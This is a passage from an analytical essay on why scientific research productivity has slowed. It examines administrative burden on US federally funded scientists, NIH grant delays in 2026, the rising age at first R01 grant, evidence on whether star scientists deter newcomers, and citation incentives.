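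Most of the 42% loss comes with having any federal grant, and special regulations account for the smaller part. Schneider and colleagues found that the 6% of respondents with the fewest administrative requirements still lost 31% of their federal research time. The quarter with the heaviest load, who typically dealt with several sets of rules, such as those on human subjects, animals or subcontracts, lost 46%.

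All these numbers are self-reported and may be biased or imprecise. About three quarters of the scientists invited to each of these two surveys did not take part, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. Respondents estimated percentages for a whole academic year from memory. The categories also overlap. A professor might count an afternoon spent with a struggling postdoc as research or as managing personnel.

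Some of the arithmetic is also doubtful. *Faculty Workload Concerns assessed by the FDP* (Masucci, 2025) puts the latest survey's result at about 12 hours a week. If respondents still divided their time as they did in 2012, they would be working about 75 hours a week. More likely, someone applied the percentage to all research time instead of only the federally funded part.

The target for administrative time should be above zero, and Leonard (2020), in *Federal Demonstration Partnership (FDP)*, a presentation at Virginia Commonwealth University, asked what a good number would be. The closest available answer comes from the 2012 respondents, who guessed that adequate administrative help would cut the share of research time spent on administration from 42% to about 31%, giving them around 20% more time for active research. Opinions varied widely, and about a quarter of them expected help to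 save no more than a tenth of their administrative time.

### Whether the burden has grown

Most of the 2012 respondents said that administrative work had increased over the previous five or six years. Schneider and colleagues had expected the reported share of time lost to rise from 2005, but it was 42.3% in both surveys. Either respondents remembered the past as less bureaucratic than it was, or they had given up other parts of their job to keep the proportion steady.

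In the 2018 survey, the share of federal research time spent on tasks other than active research rose to 44.3%. Masucci reports that the change is statistically significant, but it is small. Active research fell from 57.7% to 55.7% of the time, a relative decline of 3.5% over 13 years. Economy-wide research productivity halves in about the same time, by Bloom and colleagues' measure.

Counts of regulations show a much steeper trend. Masucci cites a 172% increase between 2013 and 2023 in federal requirements affecting research, from a tally by the Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), an association of research institutions. The National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) reports that 62% of the new or substantially changed rules agencies have issued since 1991 came between 2014 and 2024. Such counts are a poor measure of burden because they give a minor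 form the same weight as a major safety regime, and presumably count a change that simplifies a rule the same as one that complicates it.

The administrative burden may have grown since the latest survey, which dates from 2018. In January 2021 a presidential memorandum introduced broad new requirements on research security, including disclosure of foreign ties and training in export controls. Since 2023 NIH has required a data-sharing plan for every project it funds. Previously, only projects costing $500,000 or more a year needed one.

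Surveys by COGR suggest that the data policy costs institutions with more than $100 million in federal research money nearly $1.4 million a year each, and smaller ones just over $1 million. That is about 1.4% of the federal research money of a university that receives $100 million, but it would be about a tenth for one that receives $10 million. The institutions that bear the cost made these estimates, which include money and staff as well as scientists' time.

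Proposal writing is a better candidate for a burden that has grown over the long run. Gross and Bergstrom find that the success rate for standard NIH grants has fallen substantially since 1962, as the number of fundable scientists grew faster than the money. They also state that researchers now spend far more time on proposals than they used to, but the source they cite is a conference paper on modelling research funding. Answers to the same time-use survey question over several decades would be much stronger evidence.

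### Simplifying the rules

Research rules protect patients, laboratory animals, the public and taxpayers. The FDP surveys measure the time these rules take up but do not estimate the fraud or injury they prevent, so a 42% burden could in principle be justified. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, accept the need for careful oversight but argue that much of the current administrative work adds nothing to it. In animal research, for instance, the Department of Agriculture and an NIH office enforce separate sets of requirements that sometimes conflict, and some projects must satisfy both.

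The National Academies offer 53 options for reform in seven areas, from grant proposals to human-subjects research. The options follow three principles: agencies should harmonise their requirements, match the strictness of a rule to the risk, and use technology to automate compliance. Scientists could write one standard biography and submit it through one website for any federal grant. Agencies could ignore small financial discrepancies and exempt low-risk research from some reviews. The National Academies concede that officials would then manage certain risks less tightly. This is a real drawback, but slow research also does harm, including to patients.

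Earlier attempts suggest that reform has been held back more by poor implementation than by a lack of good ideas. The National Academies recommended 40 specific actions in 2016, and agencies fully carried out only a few. Congress ordered the White House budget office to create a Research Policy Board to coordinate the rules, but the office never set it up, and the board's legal authority expired in September 2021.

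Many universities add to the burden by reading federal rules as strictly as possible and adding requirements of their own, because they worry more about the penalties for breaking a rule than about the time lost following it. Meanwhile, federal agencies have been losing staff. *Downsizing vs. Streamlining*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that 22 of the 53 options deal with fragmentation between agencies, and that merging or rewriting procedures takes experienced officials with the power to do it.

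Some evidence suggests that simplification helps when it happens. In the 1990s the FDP surveyed more than 2,500 faculty members after negotiating more flexible grant rules. The faculty reported that the changes had saved them significant time, about two thirds of which had gone directly into research. Some expected ethics and safety paperwork to absorb much of the saving, and Schneider and colleagues report that new federal regulations did cut into research time over the following decade.

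### Late awards in 2026

Scientists can lose time even after a panel has recommended their grants. According to HealthDay (2026), which summarised reporting by The New York Times, NIH approved about 1,900 new and competing awards between October 2025 and late March 2026, fewer than half the usual number. That left the agency about $1 billion behind its normal schedule. The National Cancer Institute had committed about $72 million to new grants by late March, compared with nearly $250 million at the same point in past years.

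HealthDay lists several causes of the delay at NIH. A government shutdown in the autumn postponed review meetings for months. NIH had also lost thousands of employees, and one of its institutes warned that it might leave as much as $500 million unspent because it lacked the staff to process grants. A new computer check searches proposals for terms such as "racism" and "vaccination refusal", which has forced some applicants to rewrite their projects. Andrew Nixon, a spokesman for the health department, attributed the delay partly to the shutdown and said that timelines had returned to normal and that NIH intended to commit all its money.

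Delays in grant funding do harm that annual funding totals don't show. A laboratory employs specialists who took years to train, and it can't stop paying them for six months and then resume the work with the same team. Joshua Gordon, a former director of the National Institute of Mental Health, told The New York Times that people lose their jobs simply because nobody knows whether a grant will come through.

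Texas Public Radio's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* reports that Rachael Sirianni, a biomedical engineer at UMass Chan Medical School, had promising results from a drug combination for childhood cancers that spread to the brain. NIH moved its deadlines so many times that it could no longer review her follow-up application in time for 2026 funding, and she laid off the researcher who had been doing the work. Sean Eddy, a computational biologist at Harvard, lost all his funding in 2025 and has since let go almost all of his dozen or so staff. He thinks the loss has set his laboratory back ten years and, at 60, doubts he could rebuild it.

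These are individual stories, and reporters look for the people worst affected. No one has yet measured how much research the delays have prevented. The fall in awards is well documented, since independent counts by a former NIH official and by the Association of American Universities also show drops of half or more from the previous year. The fall is far too recent to have contributed to a slowdown measured over decades.

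Planning has also become harder for people who haven't applied yet. Elizabeth Ginexi, a former NIH programme officer, found that 205 of the 336 funding opportunities NIH still listed as forthcoming had passed their promised date without a full announcement. Scientists in this position tend to prepare more applications to protect themselves, which increases competition for whatever NIH does fund. Michael Lauer, who used to run NIH's external grants, told The New York Times that researchers were rewriting applications when they should have been doing science.

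## Why scientists get their first independent grant later

To compete for an R01, a scientist usually needs a doctorate, several years as a postdoctoral researcher (postdoc) in someone else's laboratory, and then a university post. American biomedical scientists now win their first R01 at about age 42. Among scientists with PhDs, the average age at first R01 from the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the part of NIH that funds cancer research, rose from 36.2 in 1990 to 44.9 in 2016 (Antman, Gorelik and colleagues, 2021, *Changes in the National Cancer Institute's R01 workforce*). The rise began to level off in the early 2000s.

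NIH's *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* shows a similar plateau across the agency. The table lists these figures alongside NIH funding rates, defined here as the share of applicants for new projects who won at least one award. Early-stage investigators finished their final degree or clinical training within the past ten years and have never held a major NIH grant. Late starters have also never held one but are past the ten-year limit. Established investigators have held one and will still have NIH money next year even if their current application fails.

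| Fiscal year | First-time awardees | Median age at first award | Funding rate, early-stage | Funding rate, late starters | Funding rate, established |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,477 | 42 | 28.0% | 16.6% | 30.8% |
| 2022 | 2,526 | 42 | 29.6% | 17.4% | 32.6% |
| 2023 | 2,465 | 42 | 29.8% | 18.0% | 31.9% |
| 2024 | 2,254 | 43 | 26.1% | 15.8% | 27.3% |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 42 | 18.9% | 10.0% | 19.6% |

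The number of first-time awardees fell by 30% between 2021 and 2025, mostly in the last year, and NIH attributes part of the drop to up-front funding. Early-stage and established investigators had similar declines, and late starters had the largest.

The steady median age is less reassuring than it looks because it covers only people who win grants. It can stay flat, or even fall, when older newcomers stop applying or are turned down. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of successful late starters fell by a third, while the number of successful early-stage investigators fell by a fifth. That difference alone would lower the median, even if no one started sooner.

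What a funder should do depends on why the age at first grant rose. If scientists start late because they have more to learn, large grants to younger people may fund them before they are ready. But if they are ready and waiting for a job, institutions are causing the delay.

### More to learn

The main version of the first explanation is the burden-of-knowledge model of Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University (the Jones who co-wrote the study of research productivity is Charles Jones). Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, starts from the fact that everyone begins life knowing nothing, however much their field has discovered. Nobody can copy a trained scientist, as a developer can copy a trained AI system. As knowledge accumulates, newcomers can study for longer, or they can master a narrower area and work with people who know the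 rest. In simplified form:

training time = breadth of expertise × depth of knowledge

Breadth is the share of a field that one person masters, and depth is the time it would take to master all of it. Suppose that mastering a field takes 10 years and newcomers study for 5. Each knows half the field, so a project that needs all of it takes two people. A generation later, mastering the field takes 18 years. Newcomers now study for 6 years and know only a third of it, so such a project takes three people.

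The full model also predicts how long people train in different fields:

1. Broader knowledge gives a researcher more ideas, but costs more to acquire.
2. People choose fields with good prospects and low training costs. As those fields become crowded, each person in them earns less, until expected lifetime income is the same everywhere.
3. Researchers spend a fixed proportion of their lifetime income on education. Equal incomes therefore lead to equal training, even where one field is much deeper than another.
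4. People in deep fields compensate by specialising more and working in larger teams.
5. As the economy grows, each generation trains for longer. If depth grows fast enough, its members still end up more specialised than their predecessors.

Jones supports the model with data on 2.1 million patents from 1975 to 1999 and birth dates for about 55,000 inventors. Among people who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Teams grew, and inventors working alone became less likely to switch technical fields between patents, which Jones interprets as a 6% increase in specialisation per decade. Patents that built on more earlier patents came from larger teams and more specialised inventors. But the average age at first patent was about 29 in 31 of 36 technical categories, as the model predicts. The ten-year age window leaves these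 averages little room to differ, which weakens this evidence, though Jones reports the same result with other windows.

His best argument is that if scientists now train for longer than they used to and still end up with narrower expertise, they must have more to learn before they reach the research frontier. This holds only if they spend the extra years learning. A postdoc who spends six years on a supervisor's experiments while waiting for a job will also finish older and without broader expertise.

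The same pattern appears among the most successful researchers. In *Age and Great Invention*, Jones (2008) studied 547 Nobel laureates and 286 notable inventors and found that the average age at which they did their great work rose by about six years over the 20th century, partly because the population got older. After adjusting for this among the Americans, Jones estimates that the age at which they became active in research rose from about 23 to 31, with no increase in productivity later in life to compensate.

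The world wars created a natural experiment by interrupting scientists' training. Future laureates who were between their first degree and their doctorate when either war broke out finished the doctorate about two years late. Those interrupted by the Second World War also made their discoveries two to three years later, although the First World War had little effect on the age of discovery. It seems they had to make up the training they had missed, but a rule requiring a doctorate for research posts would also have delayed them, whether or not they needed the knowledge.

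Physics provides better evidence that knowledge itself matters. The ages at which future physics laureates got their doctorates and made their discoveries fell in the early 20th century, reached their lowest point in the late 1920s, when quantum mechanics became established, and have risen since. According to Scientific American's *Age for Nobel-Winning Work Rises*, physicists under 40 still did over three quarters of the prize-winning work in their field in 1934. Chemistry and medicine had no such dip, although their researchers presumably worked in many of the same universities as physicists. A plausible reason is that the new theory made much of the older learning unnecessary, so young physicists could reach the frontier quickly.

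*Age dynamics in scientific creativity* (Jones and Weinberg, 2011) found that the age at which scientists in each field do great work follows changes in training and in the share of theoretical contributions. Theorists tend to peak earlier than experimenters, so a shift towards experiments would raise the average age even if nobody had more to learn. Jones and Weinberg do not claim to have identified the causes.

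### Waiting for a place

The argument that the delay is institutional rests largely on when it occurs in a career. In the NCI study, age at doctorate rose only slightly between 1990 and 2016, while the median time from doctorate to first R01 doubled from 6 years to 12. About two thirds of the increase came before the first application, while scientists were working as postdocs, looking for jobs or setting up laboratories. The rest came between the first application and the first award.

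Reviewers do not seem to have favoured older applicants. Antman and colleagues compared funding rates across nine age groups in four separate years and found no significant differences in any year. Older scientists won a growing share of grants because many more of them applied. Between 1990 and 2016, the number of applicants aged 50 to 54 rose fourfold and the number aged 65 to 69 eightfold, while the number aged 35 to 39 stayed flat. The share of grant-holders aged 44 or younger fell from 47% to 21%.

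One popular explanation is the end of mandatory retirement. From January 1994, age discrimination law barred American universities from forcing professors to retire at 70. Antman and colleagues suggest that professors who stayed on left fewer jobs for newcomers. Blau and Weinberg raise the same possibility as a concern in *Why the US science and engineering workforce is aging rapidly* (2017).

The change in the law can't account for most of the shift at NCI, because applications grew several-fold among people in their fifties and early sixties, whom the old rule would not have forced to retire. The change may have had some effect on slightly older scientists, since a 66-year-old has more reason to apply for a five-year grant if nobody can make them retire at 70. But people aged 65 or over still made up only 10% of grant-holders in 2016.

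Slower hiring probably mattered more. *Why Has Science Become an Old Man's Game?* (Fons-Rosen, Gaulé and Hrendash, 2023) studies chemistry professors at American universities, whose average age rose from 39 in 1960 to 53 in 2010. It uses a demographic model to estimate how much the profession would have aged if only one factor had changed. Later entry into faculty jobs accounted for about a quarter of the ageing. Slower hiring accounted for half, and together with later retirement it accounted for almost 80%.

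As Cold War research money and the baby boomers arrived in the 1960s, universities hired three new chemists for every one who retired. After the boom ended, this large group of scientists aged together. The doubling of the NIH budget between 1998 and 2003 had a similar effect. At the National Cancer Institute, the extra money mostly helped scientists who already had independent positions, while the share of younger grant-holders shrank.

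The chemistry results explain why the average professor is older, but not why newcomers start later. Slow hiring plausibly contributed to both. Fons-Rosen and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of graduate students now become faculty members. With so many candidates for each opening, universities can insist on a longer record.

### How much of the delay each explanation covers

Longer postdocs fit either explanation. Jones cites their growth in the life sciences as a sign that there is more to learn, but a queue for jobs would also produce it. The speed of the change is more useful for distinguishing the two explanations.

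| Measure | Period | Rise per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Age at highest degree, Nobel laureates | 20th century | 0.4 years |
| Age at first patent | after 1985 | 0.66 years |
| Age at which great scientists and inventors became active | 20th century | 0.8 years |
| Age at first NCI R01, scientists with PhDs | 1990–2016 | 3.3 years |

The first three measures come from Jones's work and cover many fields, countries and types of employer. The age at first patent also rose in companies, where researchers don't have to wait for NIH grants, so a purely institutional explanation is unlikely. But if the burden of knowledge had delayed cancer researchers at the same pace as these other groups, it would explain only one or two of the nearly nine years added between 1990 and 2016.

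This is a rough estimate. The age window in the patent data probably hides some of the increase, and cancer biology may have deepened unusually fast. Jones's model is little help with the second objection, because it predicts that people in deeper fields will specialise more but not train for longer than people in other fields.

Neither explanation predicts the plateau in the age at first grant. Knowledge kept accumulating after the early 2000s, so the burden of learning it should have kept raising the age. Competition for grants did not ease, so the wait for a first grant should have kept growing too. NIH has given early-stage applicants special consideration since 2009, and Antman and colleagues credit the policy with stopping a further rise. The policy may have helped hold the age steady, but it can't have started the plateau, because their data show the increase slowing from about 2005.

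A one-off disruption fits the timing better than a steadily growing burden. Once the large older generation had moved through the system and retirement habits had adjusted, the wait for a first grant would settle at a new length. In line with this, the number of years since grant-holders' first R01 rose from 1990 to 2010 and then hardly changed up to 2016. Scientists leaving academia may also have limited the wait. If those who would have won their first grant at 48 now take jobs in industry instead, the recorded age at first grant stops rising even though the problem is getting worse.

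Most of the recent delay in American biomedicine is therefore probably institutional, added to a much slower increase that comes from scientists having more to learn. The institutional delay seems to have worsened for a decade or two and then stabilised, so it could have contributed to a declining trend only while it was worsening.

### Whether late independence costs discoveries

Jones estimates that starting later cut the lifetime potential of great scientists and inventors by 30% over the 20th century. He concludes that this shortening of careers explains nearly half of the overall decline in what each research worker adds to productivity, which fell to about 30% of its 1900 level. The share is a little under a third on a logarithmic scale, which suits losses that multiply. Both figures cover delay from every cause, including the time people needed to learn.

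It is harder to estimate how much science loses when first grants come late, because scientists do research long before they get their own grants. The great minds Jones studied became active at about 31, roughly a decade before a typical first R01. A 38-year-old postdoc is producing results, but usually on questions that someone else chose. And if NIH funds an older scientist instead of a 37-year-old, the loss to science is the difference between what the two would have done with the money.

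NIH gives early-career researchers priority partly because they "often have newer and more high-risk ideas". A study of 12.5 million scientists, which Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans published in *Science* in May 2026, partly supports this claim. It follows a 2022 preprint by Cui, Wu and Evans, *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*. The team tracked scientists who had published at least three papers between 1960 and 2020, counting each career from the first paper (Steimer 2026, *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*). As careers went on, papers became less disruptive but more novel, meaning they combined earlier work that nobody had connected before.

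So the answer depends on which kind of originality a funder wants. Most studies of grant panels count unusual combinations as novelty, and older scientists do better by that measure. The finding on disruption has the same problems as the disruption index, which shifts with citation habits over the same decades in which a scientist ages. The team also checked its results using the text of papers and natural experiments.

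The team also found that older scientists cite older work. With each year of a scientist's career, the average age of the papers they cite rises by about one month. The paper they cite most often typically came out two years before their own first publication, according to Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news service. Evans told Steimer that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them", but the measured effect is much weaker than that. If scientists never read anything new, the average age of the papers they cite would rise by a full year each year, about twelve times the rate the team found.

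Older scientists also influence what younger ones cite. Cui and colleagues compared preprints with the published versions and concluded that older reviewers steer authors towards older references. They also found that countries with younger researchers, such as China and India, produce more disruptive work than the United States or Japan, but those countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be strong evidence about age. To study the separate question of whether senior figures keep rival ideas out of a field, economists have looked at what happens after eminent scientists die.

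Great work is fairly common in middle age. In Jones's data on laureates and inventors, 42% of great achievements came in people's thirties, 30% in their forties and 14% after 50. Only 7% came by age 26. These are shares of all great work, not the odds for any one scientist. But Jones's model adjusts for the age of the population, and it puts the peak age for great work at nearly 40 by the end of the century. A first grant at 42 would come just after that peak, with many good years left. Among the chemists, output fell markedly only after 60.

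Moving grants from scientists in their fifties to scientists in their late thirties would probably bring a modest gain, mainly in disruptive work, but no study has measured this directly. Fons-Rosen and colleagues recommend hiring more young professors, partly because recent generations are more productive than earlier ones were. However, a single burst of hiring would create another large group of scientists who age together, as hiring in the 1960s did.

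Newcomers also need to keep their funding. Of the scientists who won their first NCI R01 in 1992, 41% held one six years later. The figure was 26% for those who started in 2007 and 34% for those who started in 2011. Since 2018 NCI has offered up to two extra years of funding to early-stage investigators whose application scores meet the cut-off for established scientists. This gives them more time to produce results before they have to compete again, and makes a risky first project less of a threat to their careers.

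## Whether established leaders keep newcomers out of a field

Older scientists hold a larger share of grants than they did in 1990, which matters more if they resist new ideas. Max Planck, the physicist who started quantum theory, wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth triumphs because "its opponents eventually die" and a new generation grows up familiar with it. This claim, known as Planck's principle, is often paraphrased as "science advances one funeral at a time."

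The simplest test is whether older scientists were slower to accept theories that turned out to be right, and mostly they weren't. Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, describes a study of 78 scientists who wrote down their views on evolution between 1859, when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, and 1869. Age made little or no difference to whether they accepted the theory. Older geologists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones.

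Evolution and plate tectonics had strong evidence behind them, so scientists of any age had strong reason to accept them. Leaders may have more influence over ordinary research, where no single result is decisive and scientists compete over which questions and methods deserve attention. For example, Rudolf Schoenheimer's idea that cells continually break down their own proteins took more than 30 years to win acceptance. *Novel processes and metrics for a scientific evaluation rooted in the principles* (2017) attributes this partly to the Nobel laureate Jacques Monod's belief that proteins were permanent. One case can't show how long acceptance would have taken without Monod.

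### What happens after a leading scientist dies

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, looked for this kind of influence across American biomedicine. They identified 12,935 elite life scientists, about 5% of the relevant workforce. Each had exceptional funding, citations or patents, belonged to the US National Academy of Sciences or the National Academy of Medicine, or had won a major award early or midway through their career. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. Death makes a better test than retirement because its timing has little to do with the state of the field, whereas a scientist may retire because a line of work has stopped producing results.

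To define each star's subfields, Azoulay and colleagues took the papers from the last five years of the star's life that listed the star as last author, the position biomedical scientists reserve for the head of the laboratory. For each paper, an algorithm in PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical literature, found others with similar keywords, titles and abstracts, without using data on citations or collaborations. The resulting subfields are small. Ira Herskowitz, a yeast biologist who died in 2003, had 12, and the one built around his 1998 paper on how yeast forms spores contained 72 related papers. The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields in total.

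Azoulay and colleagues then built control subfields in the same way around papers by living stars. Each control paper came from the same journal and year as the original and had a similar number of authors and citations. The two stars' ages differed by at most five years. One of ten matches for Herskowitz's paper was a study of hepatitis C by the biophysicist Alan Perelson.

The controls matter because activity in both groups peaked about two years before the death, or the equivalent date for a living star, and then declined. Suppose that non-collaborators, meaning scientists who had never written a paper with the star, went from 100 papers to 80 in the control subfields but only to 87 in the subfields that lost a star. The estimated effect of the death is 87 ÷ 80, a rise of about 9%, even though the number of papers fell. The actual estimates, all relative to controls, are:

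| Papers in the subfield after the star's death | Change |
|---|---|
| All authors except the star | +5% (not clearly different from zero) |
| Former collaborators | −21% |
| Non-collaborators | +8.6% |
| Non-collaborators, least-cited quarter of papers | −3% (not clearly different from zero) |
| Non-collaborators, papers between the top 5% and top 1% by citations | +26% |
| Non-collaborators, most-cited 1% of papers | +38% |

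The number of NIH awards supporting this research also fell among collaborators, by 23%, and rose among non-collaborators, by 12%. Both changes in publishing were gradual, and after five years non-collaborators' extra papers fully offset the drop in collaborators' papers. Neither trend was visible before the death, and non-collaborators published more whether the death was sudden or expected.

The effect is modest in absolute terms. Non-collaborators published a little over three papers a year in the average subfield, so an 8.6% rise is about one extra paper every three or four years. Across a star's seven or so subfields, the increase is roughly two papers a year.

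Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They were new to the topic but not necessarily young, so this was not simply a younger generation taking over after the star's death, as Planck's principle would suggest. The entrants worked on the subfield's central questions, drew on recent research from other areas, and mostly did not build on the star's papers.

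The new papers did not radically displace earlier work, according to the disruption index, and Azoulay and colleagues describe many small revolutions that left older approaches in place. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) credits their study with "empirically confirming" Planck's claim. That goes too far, because the study shows that a leader's presence affects who enters a field, but not that established scientists were defending false theories.

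### Deliberate blocking or deterrence

Stars are unlikely to keep rivals out by using formal positions to control journals and grants. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on an NIH review panel and another three edited a journal, and leaving these six out hardly changes the results. These counts don't cover the anonymous reviews that a star writes for journals edited by someone else.

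To look for other barriers, Azoulay and colleagues split the subfields at the median of each of several characteristics and compared how much non-collaborators' output rose in each group. The last six rows of the table cover only the subfields of the more highly cited stars, where most of the entry occurred.

| Characteristic | Rise where it was low | Rise where it was high |
|---|---|---|
| Star's citations | 4% | 13% |
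| Star's NIH funding | 1% | 18% |
| Similarity of the subfield's papers to one another | 22% | 7% |
| Share of references that stay within the subfield | 17% | 10% |
| Closeness of the co-author network | 14% | 7% |
| Editorials by the star's collaborators | 16% | 9% |
| Star's collaborators on NIH panels | 14% | −8% |
| Collaborators' share of the subfield's NIH funding | 19% | 9% |

The first two rows suggest that stars deter newcomers. The more eminent the star, the more newcomers entered the subfield after the star's death, as if they had previously thought it not worth contesting. The middle rows suggest that agreement on methods and a close-knit community also deter newcomers, even after the star has died. The last three suggest that some of the star's collaborators take over as gatekeepers and, unlike most stars, hold positions that let them keep newcomers out.

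This evidence is weaker than the main result. The timing of a death is close to random, but whether a subfield is close-knit is not, so the comparisons show only correlations. The differences between more and less coherent subfields are not statistically significant, and the −8% estimate is very imprecise and comes from only 1,552 subfields. Funding could also be a simpler explanation for part of the pattern, because a heavily funded scientist's death presumably frees grant money that could attract newcomers who had never felt intimidated.

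Research on citations gives some support to the idea that established leaders deter newcomers. In the 2026 study by Cui and colleagues, older researchers were more likely than younger ones to criticise recent papers but less likely to have their own work criticised, according to *Why science is becoming less innovative*, an Economist article reprinted in Hindustan Times. Deference to senior figures would produce that gap. The criticism is harder to interpret. In their 2022 preprint, Cui and colleagues counted any citation that contrasted or compared two works as critical, which would include many polite comparisons.

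Leaders also influence which work their own teams cite. Cui's group examined more than 190,000 teams, focusing on those whose corresponding author, who takes responsibility for a paper, changed between publications. Teams cited considerably more recent work under a younger corresponding author, according to ERR Novaator's *Analüüs*, from Estonia's public broadcaster.

Some of the pressure on leaders to stay with old topics comes from their audience. In an interview with Steimer, James Evans, one of Cui's co-authors, compares well-known scholars to ageing musicians whose fans want to hear the old hits. A scientist who keeps getting invitations and grants for a famous early result has little reason to leave the topic, and may end up dominating it without trying to exclude anyone.

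### Gains and losses for science as a whole

The entrants' success doesn't show that science as a whole gained. Azoulay and colleagues found that the entrants published no more papers in total and won no more grants than before. They had moved effort from other topics into the star's subfields, and nobody knows what they would have discovered had they stayed. The rise in highly cited papers in the star's subfields is encouraging, but it doesn't measure what other subfields lost.

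The estimates also leave out the star's own papers, so that they don't show a decline just because the star stopped publishing. This is a substantial omission, because the average star in the sample had written 138 papers with more than 8,000 citations. Former collaborators also lost an adviser and perhaps techniques that nobody had written down. Earlier research by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang found that collaborators published less after a star's death, especially if they worked on subjects similar to the star's. Anyone who wanted to push leaders out to make room for newcomers would have to count these losses too.

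A leader's control of a field may even be useful for a time. Azoulay and colleagues point out that a young field can progress faster if its members share assumptions and methods, and that the prospect of leading a field may motivate people to take risks. For these reasons they decline to draw policy conclusions. In their working paper they had gone further, concluding that star scientists hold on to their position "a bit too long".

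It is also hard to tell whether a leader's ideas last because they are good or because the leader is famous. A study published in *PNAS* in October 2026 followed about 206,000 scientists with careers of more than 40 years. Their chance of publishing a highly disruptive paper fell with experience, but their chance of publishing one that later work did not displace rose from about 1% to 2.2%, according to 王方's (2026) China Science Daily report, *资深科学家的颠覆性成果“更长久”*. The researchers suggest that senior scientists' greater funding, citations and media attention may help their papers stay influential. Balazs Aczel, a Hungarian researcher who was not involved, said that young scientists with disruptive ideas may also invite senior colleagues to sign their papers for strategic reasons, so readers can't tell from the senior name whose idea it was.

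Biomedical scientists cluster in many small, fairly independent subfields, so the results may not apply outside biomedicine. In particle physics, the people who control the expensive equipment may favour insiders to succeed them. Mathematicians often work alone, which may make it easier for newcomers to enter their fields. Azoulay and colleagues also leave open whether the same pattern would hold in companies, which choose projects partly for their commercial prospects.

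### Whether leaders have become more entrenched

A small elite holds a large share of grants and citations. Even among the 452 stars, the median scientist received about $11 million from NIH over a career, while one received $330 million, more than 4% of the group's total. The most cited star had about twelve times as many citations as the median. But these are career totals for one sample, and the same inequality may have existed in 1950. To show that entrenchment has contributed to the slowdown, researchers would need to find that the top 1% of scientists have held a growing share of money or citations over several decades, and that newcomers have entered their fields less often as a result.

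Longer careers, like those of the cancer researchers funded by NIH, are a more plausible source of change. Cui and colleagues found in their preprint that topics turned over more slowly in fields with a larger share of scientists who had been publishing for 20 years or more. Fields usually aged before their turnover slowed, which is consistent with older scientists holding a field back. But a field with fewer open questions might also attract fewer young people first and then run out of new topics. Cui and colleagues say they cannot identify the cause.

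Cui and colleagues (2026) looked for firmer evidence in the end of mandatory retirement at American universities in 1994, using Britain, which kept compulsory retirement until 2011, as the comparison. They concluded that the American change caused scientists there to cite older work. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object that the difference is only about 0.3 years and is statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999. They add that the average age of references has been rising worldwide for the past century, through many changes in retirement rules.

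The ages at which stars died give another reason to doubt that late retirement did much harm. Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, while the deaths of older stars had a small and uncertain effect. If leaders blocked newcomers mainly by staying past the usual retirement age, the deaths of older stars should have had the larger effect. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) similarly suggests that a leader's position and influence often matter more than age alone. Mandatory retirement at 70 would therefore miss many of the scientists who deter the most newcomers.

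Specialisation could have helped leaders of any age keep newcomers out. As scientists narrow their expertise, an outsider has more to learn before entering a subfield, and a few well-connected laboratories may find it easier to dominate. Nobody has shown that this happened. The main estimates in the study of star scientists' deaths pool nearly three decades of data, so they can't show whether stars deterred more people in 2000 than in 1975.

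Even a large increase in entrenchment would explain little of the long decline in research productivity. Suppose that leaders deterred nobody in the 1930s, but that by the 2000s removing them would have raised output in every field by 38%, the largest increase in the table of effects. On a logarithmic scale, that change would account for less than a tenth of the 41-fold fall in economy-wide research productivity. The true share would be lower because newcomers to a field give up work elsewhere.

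## How citation counts steer scientists towards established topics

Citation counts affect which topics scientists choose because universities use them in decisions on hiring, promotion and pay. More authors might cite a new paper on a crowded topic than one on an unexplored topic. Bhattacharya and Packalen (2020), in *Stagnation and Scientific Incentives*, argue that this imbalance has drawn scientists away from new ideas and is the root cause of the slowdown. They reject the view that good ideas are running out.

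### The life cycle of an idea

Bhattacharya and Packalen divide the life of a successful idea into three phases:

1. **Exploration.** A few scientists try the idea out in different settings. Much of what they learn is where it fails, which rarely gets into journals, and the papers they do publish attract few citations.
2. **Breakthrough.** Someone finds a promising use for the idea. Many more scientists take it up, and the leading papers collect a flood of citations.
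3. **Incremental advance.** The idea has matured and each further study adds less. But so many people now work on it that even minor papers get cited.

Their main example begins in 1967, when biologists isolated a heat-resistant bacterium near a hot spring in Yellowstone. In 1976 another group isolated its DNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA. Neither result attracted much attention. In the 1980s Kary Mullis invented the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a piece of DNA millions of times through repeated heating and cooling. The heat ruined the enzyme first used, so scientists had to add more in every cycle. The hot-spring enzyme survived the heat, so a machine could run the whole process cheaply. PCR became a basic tool of biology and won Mullis a Nobel Prize.

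The gene-editing tool CRISPR has a similar history. Dozens of scientists studied the underlying DNA sequences in relative obscurity for 20 years after their discovery in 1987. These cases show that a breakthrough can depend on work that few people cited at the time. But universities were already counting citations during the early research on CRISPR, so the cases aren't evidence that citation counting has stopped such work.

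### When a scientist leaves exploration

Suppose a department scores its scientists partly on colleagues' opinion of their work and partly on citations. Colleagues admire a bold attempt, so they give exploration 50 points and incremental work 30. Citations give exploration 10 points and incremental work 40. If w is the weight on citations, then:

payoff = (1 − w) × colleagues' opinion + w × citation score

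| Weight on citations | Payoff from exploration | Payoff from incremental work | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 30 | Exploration |
| 20% | 42 | 32 | Exploration |
| 40% | 34 | 34 | Either |
| 60% | 26 | 36 | Incremental work |
| 100% | 10 | 40 | Incremental work |

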